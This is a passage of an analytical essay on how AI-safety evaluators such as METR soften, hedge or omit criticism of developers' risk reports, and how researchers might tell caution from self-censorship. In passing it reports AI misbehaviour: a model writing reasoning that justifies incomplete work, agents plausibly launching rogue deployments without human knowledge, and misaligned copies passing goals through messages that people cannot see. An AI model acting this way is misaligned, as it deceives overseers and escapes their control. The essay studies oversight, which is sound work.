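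An appendix to the updated review quotes this objection in full and explains that METR removed it because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer. METR also removed a minor objection. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic's report left out "modest" and so slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to put the word back.

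Seven of the original nine objections remain in the updated review, including some that weaken Anthropic's argument more than the two METR removed. For instance, the lowest probability staff could choose in the survey was "<50%", so even if everyone chose it, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

Aligning the claims in the two versions shows that METR replaced a firm criticism in the original summary with a firm statement that there was nothing to criticise. A count of hedges would miss this change of judgement because neither sentence contains a hedge. It would also score the updated review as slightly less certain, because the new sentence is 21 words shorter and the hedges elsewhere in the summary therefore make up a slightly larger share of the text.

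"We did not have any issues" is misleading on its own, because METR did have an issue with the report it received. According to a footnote, the sentence assumes that Anthropic will make the correction. Someone who quoted the summary without the footnote would credit Anthropic with a revision it had not yet published. METR recommends that readers use the original review.

The milder wording is justified if Anthropic made the changes. A researcher can check by looking in Anthropic's revised report for a statement about the missing answer and for the word "modest". If either is absent, METR's updated review is milder than the published report warrants, and the researcher should check whether METR corrected the review.

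Before finishing the original review, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have vetoed publication. Any criticism that METR dropped between March and 27 April would appear in neither published version.

### Smaller changes in METR's reviews on sabotage

METR had published another pair of reviews in March. These covered Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning that it acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the version it received on 11 February and a revised version from 3 March. The assessments in the two executive summaries are identical, so the changes are visible only in the body of each review:

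| Subject | Review of February version | Review of March version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor disagreements with Anthropic | "many" | "a number of" |
| Claims in doubt because the model had misbehaved in tests | "multiple claims" (three listed) | "two claims" |
| Differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | "significant enough" to weaken Anthropic's argument | "plausibly significant enough" |
| METR's own test results, in the same sentence | "very uncertain" | No qualification |
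| Claim that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | "Mostly agree" | "Agree" |

METR changed "many" to "a number of", which sounds less harsh, but it had good reason to do so because the number of minor issues fell from 15 to 9. The number of significant issues also fell, from 8 to 6. One of the removed issues was METR's objection that Anthropic had looked for the source of dangerous goals mainly in one stage of training. Without that objection, METR moved from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" on the claim about training.

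The added "plausibly" is harder to explain. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because it was similar to Opus 4.5. In the first review, METR replied that the two models differed too much for this to be very reassuring. In the second, METR wrote only that they plausibly differed that much, which softened the criticism. But in the same sentence, METR also stopped calling its own test results "very uncertain", which made its evidence sound firmer. Because METR removed one hedge and added another, a simple count of hedges would show no change.

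Anthropic's revised report may have prompted the new wording. METR also discloses that, during Anthropic's review before publication, it rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the two models differed in scale and training. The reworded sentence is about those differences, so it is probably the issue METR meant. But METR includes the same disclosure in both reviews and does not say which words it changed. METR may also have reconsidered the wording on its own.

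The appendix to each review lists nine removed issues, one of which METR had already treated as resolved. It does not list the issues that METR kept but reworded, and states only that METR updated the text of "a small number of issues". There appear to be two. One is the issue about Opus 4.5, from which METR also removed a request for experimental evidence. The other concerned whether a misaligned model could spread its goals through messages between copies of itself. METR dropped its point that a plain-text message can still have an effect that people can't see.

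If each of these issues counts as one change, METR listed nine of the eleven changes individually and mentioned the other two only in general terms. By Zhu's definitions, the strict rate would be 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, and the lenient rate would be zero. METR therefore disclosed far more than the typical developer in Zhu's study, although this is only one pair and a coder might classify the two rewordings differently. The two changes that METR did not list individually matter most for a study of hedging, because they changed the wording but kept the criticism.

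Zhu found a similar gap at Anthropic. When Anthropic revised its safety policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, it published a redline (a copy with every edit marked) and written summaries of the changes. The redline showed all five material changes, but the summaries did not identify two of them by the strict standard. An evaluator could also publish a redline, with a reason beside each edit that affects a claim.

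All nine removals in METR's second review favoured Anthropic, and METR added no new issues. This one-sided pattern is to be expected because Anthropic had revised its report to answer METR's criticisms, though it would be a warning sign in a developer's safety policy. Counting how many removals correspond to an identifiable correction is more useful. For the reviews on automated research, METR named the expected correction in both cases. For the sabotage reviews, it named a correction for only one of the nine removals, where Anthropic had added the missing information. For the other eight, a researcher would have to compare the two versions of Anthropic's report to look for a correction.

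An evaluator can delete an issue but keep the observation behind it. METR removed a minor issue about Opus 4.6 writing reasoning to justify incomplete work, but the observation remains in the second review's list of the model's misbehaviour. A coder who looked only at the list of issues would think that METR had withdrawn the observation.

### When only one version is public

METR has disclosed a larger reduction in criticism that outsiders cannot examine. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains 9 minor and 3 significant issues. According to a footnote, an earlier version had 17 minor and 6 significant ones. The total fell from 23 to 12, but METR must have removed more than 11 issues, because some of the 12 were new. METR explains that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the problems METR had raised. That may well be true, but outsiders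 cannot match each missing criticism to a correction without the earlier version. METR's review of the February 2026 sabotage report also began with 23 open issues, but readers can look up all eight that METR removed from that review.

Outsiders have even less to compare for METR's report on GPT-5. They have only Sato's list of METR's redactions and his statement that these did not affect "our conclusions or tone".

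Sato's statement is credible, because he worked at METR and could describe the material, and because an evaluator can remove a confidential detail without changing the sentence that depends on it. But he seems to use "tone" to mean METR's prose, and readers also respond to the evidence around it. The missing material could therefore affect how they judge the report even if METR's sentences stayed the same. The exact wording of OpenAI's assurances might show that the company had promised less than a summary suggests, and a long extract of the model's reasoning might worry readers more than a short one.

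To check his statement, someone would have to match the claims in the draft to those in the published text. METR could allow this without publishing the draft by letting an independent reader, under a confidentiality agreement, mark the changes and publish only the counts. It could also publish a hash of each draft before the developer reviews it, so that if METR later released the draft, anyone could confirm that it was the original.

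Sato thought a review by the developer was reasonable for a public report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That is a fair description of the report's purpose, but journalists and officials may rely on the report more than METR intended.

METR's other statements about redaction lend Sato some support. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November 2026, it publicly complained about what Anthropic had removed. Because METR sometimes says that redactions did harm, it is more believable when it says they did not.

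### The redacted report on Anthropic's pace of development

In posts reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR wrote that because of Anthropic's redactions to the November 2026 report, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". METR also said that the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The public estimate may therefore be vague partly because of METR's evidence and partly because of Anthropic's edits, and only someone with the full report could tell how much each contributed.

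Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision. His reasons for the redactions, commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping others speed up, are plausible, but they apply to the evidence an outsider would need to judge whether METR's conclusion was too mild or too alarming.

METR has shown how a trusted reader can judge redactions without revealing them. When Anthropic redacted five passages from its sabotage report, METR read the full text and assessed the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements. It broadly accepted the redactions, but found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property,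 and that Anthropic could have published some information from another. A third party could apply the same test to the redactions in METR's own report, which METR is poorly placed to judge because it wrote the text and has an interest in seeming independent.

McCandlish's statement is also a parallel account of METR's findings. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He passed on METR's reassuring finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself, and its alarming finding that development could accelerate further. But he left out METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed. He also didn't mention that METR found no convincing evidence that anything would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months, or that it criticized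 Anthropic's public risk report for understating the acceleration. A short statement has to leave out a lot, so these gaps are weak evidence that he omitted anything deliberately. They still show why a researcher should never substitute the developer's summary for the evaluator's report.

METR based that last criticism partly on comparing two versions of the risk report. According to ETV Bharat, it had read both the public version and a private one that outsiders can't see. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis of the pace of its research. Once it does, a researcher can compare its claims with METR's, although the two may rely on different data.

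### System cards and other summaries by developers

A developer's summary can be clearer than the evaluator's report. When someone asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato answered that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that METR's report should have specified this. He pointed out that the passage on METR's evaluation in OpenAI's system card was clearer. A coder comparing the two texts would mark this as a detail that the developer added. It tells readers which model METR's conclusion applies to without making the conclusion milder or harsher.

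Other summaries are too general to match to specific claims in another account. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* states that the Anthropic team largely agreed with METR's 2025 review and with a second, internal review, but did not endorse every concern in them. That sentence alone does not show which of METR's three significant criticisms the team accepted.

The survey of Anthropic's staff is a better example, because several documents describe the same 16 people. In its sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Its system card for the model, as quoted by METR, added that three of them had at first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. The sabotage report alone therefore makes the staff look unanimous, although almost a third of them had initially disagreed.

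METR's own account also changed. In both of its March reviews, METR wrote that all five had switched to negative answers after Anthropic followed up. By the end of April, it knew that one of the five had never directly answered. A careful reader in March could have found the five initial answers by comparing the sabotage report with the system card, but the missing answer became known only because Anthropic told METR privately.

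## Deciding whether softer wording is caution or self-censorship

Researchers who find that an evaluator's wording became softer usually have to infer why, because evaluators seldom explain such choices. METR explained more than most in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls. METR was reluctant to contest redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that it could not fully defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

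METR wrote that it still stood by its claims and conclusions. That is a reasonable defence, since a report that included every weak and irrelevant criticism would be worse. Leaving out a claim because the evidence is thin counts as caution, even if the claim would have embarrassed a company.

A commenter on the report's Substack version was harsher, writing that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," the commenter added. The comment leaves out both reasons METR gave. But METR did put the sentence in a paragraph about its relationships with companies, so the commenter had some grounds for linking it to them.

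Whether METR was being cautious or censoring itself depends on how it treated flattering claims that were as weak and irrelevant as the unflattering ones it left out. It applied one standard if it left those out too, but demanded more evidence for criticism than for praise if it kept them. METR mentions omitting unflattering claims but doesn't mention omitting flattering ones. Its summary does thank the companies' staff for their "substantial effort", which is favourable and has no bearing on the risk, but acknowledgements are a convention and prove little. Settling the question would require a list of the claims METR considered and dropped.

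A word count can't detect self-censorship by omission. Suppose a report of 10,000 words contains 200 hedges, and its writers delete a 100-word criticism that contains two of them. The hedge rate stays at 20 per 1,000 words. A word count also misses avoided comparisons. For example, METR could describe each company's monitoring accurately and firmly without writing which company's was worst.

METR made a similar disclosure about its August report on the Hugging Face attack, written with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the two groups edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also wrote that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their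 judgement calls. That motive is more public-spirited than protecting their own access, but if it led them to write something milder than they believed, that would still be self-censorship, because they would have done so to avoid an unwanted consequence.

### Patterns that could separate the two

Since most evaluators disclose less than this, a researcher has to look for patterns that are more likely under one explanation than the other.

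| What to compare | If the evaluator is censoring itself | If the evaluator is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming and reassuring claims | Hedges rise only in alarming claims | Hedges rise in both |
| Hedges, error bars and access | Hedges rise although error bars are no wider and access is no thinner | Hedges rise when the evidence gets worse |
| Reports on different developers | Wording softens only towards the developer that controls access | Wording softens wherever the evidence is weak |
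| Hedged warnings and later events | Warnings prove right more often than their wording implied | Warnings prove right about as often as implied |
| Public and private texts | The public text is softer | Both express the same doubt |

None of these comparisons is decisive, because each pattern can have another cause.

The main finding of the *Frontier Risk Report* shows why uneven hedging is hard to interpret. METR believed that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In the same sentence, it added that the agents "did not have the means to make them highly robust". "We believe" applies to both claims, but only the alarming one also has "plausibly". The extra hedge could be a sign of deference to the companies, or it could be honest, because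 an agent's motives are probably harder to test than its skills. Alarming claims often concern the newest abilities, which evaluators have had the least time to study, so hedges can increase in those claims alone even if no evaluator is afraid to speak plainly.

Error bars can help check whether softer wording reflects caution, because they show how much uncertainty the evaluator calculated. In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times is wider, which makes sense because METR may have had doubts that the statistical interval leaves out, such as whether benchmark scores reflect real progress. Its phrase "high uncertainty" therefore matches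 its numbers, but would have needed explaining if the interval had been 1.8 to 2.0.

Many important findings have no error bars, or none that outsiders can assess. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR expressed the right amount of doubt about it.

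Access can also get worse without any change in the formal terms. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. If OpenAI used that power more often during one assessment than another, Apollo would have reason to hedge more, but an outsider comparing the two agreements would see no difference. Access can also change within a single project. The Hugging Face investigators initially had two days at OpenAI, which grew to six over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

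An evaluator looks more suspicious if it softens its wording only for the developer that controls its access. METR's November study is evidence against a simple charge of self-censorship, because METR reached an alarming conclusion about a company that had just given it 11 weeks with internal data. However, an alarming claim can also be flattering. A company whose AI speeds up its own research may be dangerous, but it also looks impressive to investors. Mowshowitz notes that the finding was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying.

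METR's criticism that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration was probably less welcome, because it questioned the company's own account. Coders should rate how unwelcome each claim would be to the developer separately from how alarming it is, because self-censorship is likely to affect unwelcome claims most.

This comparison can also miss self-censorship. Every leading developer has unreleased models that evaluators would like to test, so evaluators may not feel entirely free when writing about any of them. If METR and Redwood softened their report because they feared deterring developers in general, they might also soften their wording about OpenAI's competitors. METR also avoided comparing companies, which removed some of the sentences where unequal treatment would have been easiest to see.

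Later events can show whether warnings were too weak. Suppose readers take "may" to mean a 40% chance, and an evaluator uses it in 20 unrelated warnings, 16 of which prove right. If 40% were the correct figure, 16 or more would prove right only about three times in 10,000. But with only five warnings, four or more would prove right 9% of the time. Real warnings are also seldom unrelated, because one jump in a model's abilities can make several come true together.

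Even a warning that was clearly too weak may have been sincere. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If he had published a mild warning based on that forecast, it would have been too weak even though he hadn't censored himself.

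### When the public and private texts differ

Comparing an evaluator's public and private writing comes closest to showing what it believes. Similarly, a mismatch between stock analysts' recommendations and their forecasts helped to reveal strategic bias. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each participating company before it wrote the public one. If METR told a company that its monitoring "would fail" but, on the same evidence, told the public that it "might fail", the difference would strongly suggest self-censorship or an imposed edit. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are less useful here because METR published both versions.

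The investigator should compare private and public reports only on claims that depend on evidence available in both. A private report can include confidential test results that justify a firm conclusion, while the public version must support its conclusions without them. People can also exaggerate in private messages, since they often write more carelessly to colleagues than to the public.

Personal posts by an evaluator's staff are easier to find, but they are a poor substitute. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. The investigator said these were personal views, not those of an employer or the other investigators. A report by several people can't easily include one person's forecast, so its absence from the official text would not show that anyone had suppressed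 it.

An official doubt is more informative when an author repeats it in their own name. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and wrote in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". On X, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He had no obvious need to repeat the point, let alone so bluntly, which suggests the doubt in the report was sincere.

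METR's progress report for March to June 2026 offers a weaker comparison. METR praised the *Frontier Risk Report* there as the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, but kept the word "plausibly" when it restated the main finding. Because METR was promoting its work, it would have been tempted to drop the hedge if it had privately thought the finding was certain. However, developers can read the progress report too, so the same pressure to soften the wording could have applied to both documents.

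### Putting numbers on the inference

Some patterns should change a researcher's mind more than others, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

- probability of self-censorship after seeing a pattern = *p* × *s* ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *c*]

*p* is the prior, the probability of self-censorship before looking at the wording. The probability of seeing the pattern is *s* if the evaluator is censoring itself and *c* if it is only being cautious. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured any of these probabilities for AI evaluators.

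Suppose 100 evaluators have each had a dispute with a developer. With a prior of 20%, 20 of them are censoring themselves and 80 are cautious. If the overall hedge rate rises in 60% of the self-censoring group and 40% of the cautious group, that is 12 and 32 evaluators. Of the 44 whose hedge rate rose, 12 are censoring themselves, so finding a general rise increases the probability of self-censorship only from 20% to 27%.

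Suppose the researcher now separates the claims and finds the rise only in alarming ones. If this happens in 50% of the self-censoring group and 10% of the cautious group, it applies to 10 self-censoring evaluators and eight cautious ones. The probability of self-censorship is now 10 out of 18, or 56%.

| Finding | Probability if self-censoring | Probability if cautious | Resulting probability of self-censorship |
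|---|---|---|---|
| Overall hedge rate rose, claims not separated | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Rise confined to alarming claims | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Rise not confined to alarming claims | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| No rise | 40% | 60% | 14% |

Separating the claims is worth the effort because it can raise or lower the estimate a lot. Finding no rise in the hedge rate lowers the probability of self-censorship only from 20% to 14%, because an evaluator can also censor itself by leaving claims out, which may not raise its hedge rate.

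Even a 56% probability is not enough to accuse anyone, because nearly half of the evaluators with the suspicious pattern in this example did nothing wrong. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With the same pattern, a prior of 5% gives a probability of 21%, while a prior of 50% gives 83%. Two researchers with different priors could therefore agree on every count and still disagree about the motive.

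Before examining the wording, the researcher should use the evaluator's circumstances to estimate how likely self-censorship is. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators.

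Both companies gave a different account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. On Anthropic's account, the prior probability of self-censorship should be higher for a new evaluator than for an established one, because a new evaluator has more reason to anticipate objections. METR's statements about how relationships affected its judgement are a reason to put the prior probability for METR above zero, but an evaluator hiding its motives would probably not have made them.

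The calculation so far leaves out imposed edits, which can produce the same pattern as self-censorship. Suppose the priors are 20% for self-censorship, 20% for an imposed edit and 60% for caution, and an imposed edit is as likely as self-censorship to confine the rise to alarming claims. After seeing that pattern, the researcher should put self-censorship and an imposed edit at 38% each and caution at 23%. More counting won't distinguish self-censorship from an imposed edit, but a record of the developer's requests might.

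A researcher could also combine patterns. If unchanged error bars were twice as likely under self-censorship as under caution, finding them alongside the rise in alarming claims would increase the probability of self-censorship from 56% to 71%. This assumes the two patterns provide independent evidence. If both came from a new editor who adds "may" to every accusation, the calculation would count the same evidence twice.

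### The precedent in climate science

Climate assessment is the closest precedent for this problem, because researchers have compared its warnings with later measurements and counted its expressions of certainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews climate research for governments. Critics often accuse it of exaggerating.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to understate their predictions, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They find this tendency in several comparisons between IPCC projections and later events. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. However, the IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and the next three were broadly in line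 with observed temperatures. The IPCC's conclusions about hurricanes were also close to those of a separate expert group.

Some of the understatement came from leaving things out. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The writing team did not trust the available models of how fast the polar ice sheets might start to flow, so it assumed that the flow would stay about the same. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. The team had other options, such as presenting its range as a probable minimum. In interviews, several members said that their decision was the best judgement possible at the time.

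Some evidence also suggests that scientists' private views differ from their public ones. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many IPCC scenarios were worse than those in the report. Brysse and colleagues take him to mean that scientists toned down their conclusions to protect their credibility. If so, this was self-censorship, but the scientists feared their readers' reaction rather than the loss of access. Another ozone scientist, Neil Harris, said that industry attacks on a 1995 IPCC chapter's author had made later authors more cautious.

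A false alarm can have the same effect. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". This is an unusually clear case of an organisation becoming more guarded after a dated event, because NASA announced the change itself. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

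Yet Brysse and colleagues don't think fear is the main explanation, because the pattern is international and older than many of the political attacks. They also found it in debates where nobody had money or policy at stake. For example, many geologists resisted for years the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for startling conclusions than for dull ones. Brysse and colleagues suggest that this tendency may be stronger in groups writing assessments than in individuals. This is relevant to evaluators, who often publish under their organisation's name.

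RealClimate (2019), a blog about climate science, was "unconvinced by this thesis" and attributed the examples, including the ice sheets, to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this account, the IPCC's authors left out rapid ice loss because they could not calculate it, not because it was frightening. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could check whether scientists also left out good news they could not calculate. The same check would work for METR's omitted claims.

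*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) is the study closest to a hedge count. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and express probability with defined terms such as "likely", which means 66% to 100%. The study counted 3,191 of these ratings and terms in the IPCC's 2013 volume on physical science. In the volume's summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower. The most certain categories never exceeded 8% in any part of the volume compared this way.

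They called this language "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and offered three reasons:

- The IPCC's own guidelines favour cautious ratings. They also let authors state established facts with no rating at all, so a count misses the most certain findings.
- The subject is complex. A single firm effect can have many uncertain causes, each with its own rating. For example, the IPCC stated as fact that the climate system had taken up energy, then rated its confidence in ten contributing factors, six of them at medium or low.
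- Political attacks may make scientists more guarded, which the study calls "seepage".

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues suggest that seepage may be the main reason the IPCC underestimates climate impacts. Their count does not establish this, because the guidelines and the complexity of the subject would produce many medium ratings even without attacks on climate scientists. They also covered only one report, so they could not show whether the language became more cautious after an attack.

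One of their results does offer evidence about outside pressure. Government representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but not the detailed chapters. If governments had routinely weakened the certainty terms, the summary should have had lower average ratings. Its average confidence was 3.3 on the five-point scale, within the range of 3.1 to 3.5 for averages elsewhere in the main text. Governments could still have influenced which findings appeared in the summary, just as a developer can affect an evaluator's report without adding hedges.

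The climate studies make uneven hedging weaker evidence of fear. A constant habit of restraint would affect reports before and after a dispute equally, so it would not show up as a shift. But as AI models become more capable, evaluators have more startling things to report, and a habit of restraint could make them hedge those claims more. Suppose this raises from 10% to 30% the chance that a cautious evaluator's hedging increases only in alarming claims. With the original 20% prior for self-censorship, seeing that pattern would raise the probability of self-censorship to 29% instead of 56%.

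### Reasons to hedge less

Evaluators also have reasons to write more firmly, which can hide the effect of a dispute. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than two million Twitter posts about scientific findings and found that people shared the more uncertain posts less often. The pattern also held in an experiment with posts that a language model had written to sound more or less certain. An evaluator that wants attention therefore has a reason to remove hedges. If it removed as many as a dispute led it to add, its hedge rate would not change.

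In an August 2025 post, METR described facing this kind of choice when presenting a study of experienced software developers. The developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, though they had expected the tools to speed them up. METR considered a chart title built around "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but started instead from the blunter "AI Slows Down Developers" and added context about who and what it had studied.

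The milder title, about overestimation, had better statistical support. The confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero, whereas the gap between the developers' expectations and the result was large. METR also thought that the gap was more likely to recur in other settings. It chose the blunter title, about the slowdown, because it was confident in the measurement and felt that the milder one would understate the result. It also worried that playing down the slowdown would distort the findings if its own views about AI were wrong.

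The study is good evidence that METR will publish a blunt result that conflicts with its expectations, since many of its researchers believed AI was advancing quickly. It is weaker evidence about how METR writes when a developer could withdraw access, because it did not accuse any developer of unsafe work. The episode also shows that milder wording can be better supported. If METR had chosen the milder title, a critic could have mistaken a sound statistical judgement for timidity.

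The same post gives an innocent reason for METR to hedge more from 2025 onwards. Many readers had taken its earlier finding about the length of tasks AI can complete to apply to all tasks, although METR had meant only software tasks that a program could score. METR wished it had made this clearer in places such as its blog post, so it put more caveats in the main chart of the new study. A researcher who found more hedging after a dispute in late 2025 would need to rule out this explanation before blaming the dispute.

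METR wrote that it tries not to sacrifice accuracy for reach, and generally puts accuracy ahead of influence. A researcher can test this by comparing its reports with the short posts that promote them, where hedges limit reach the most. If METR dropped hedges from its posts about every developer, a wish for attention could explain it. If it dropped them from alarming claims about most developers but kept them for the one whose next model it was waiting to test, a wish for attention would not be enough to explain the difference.
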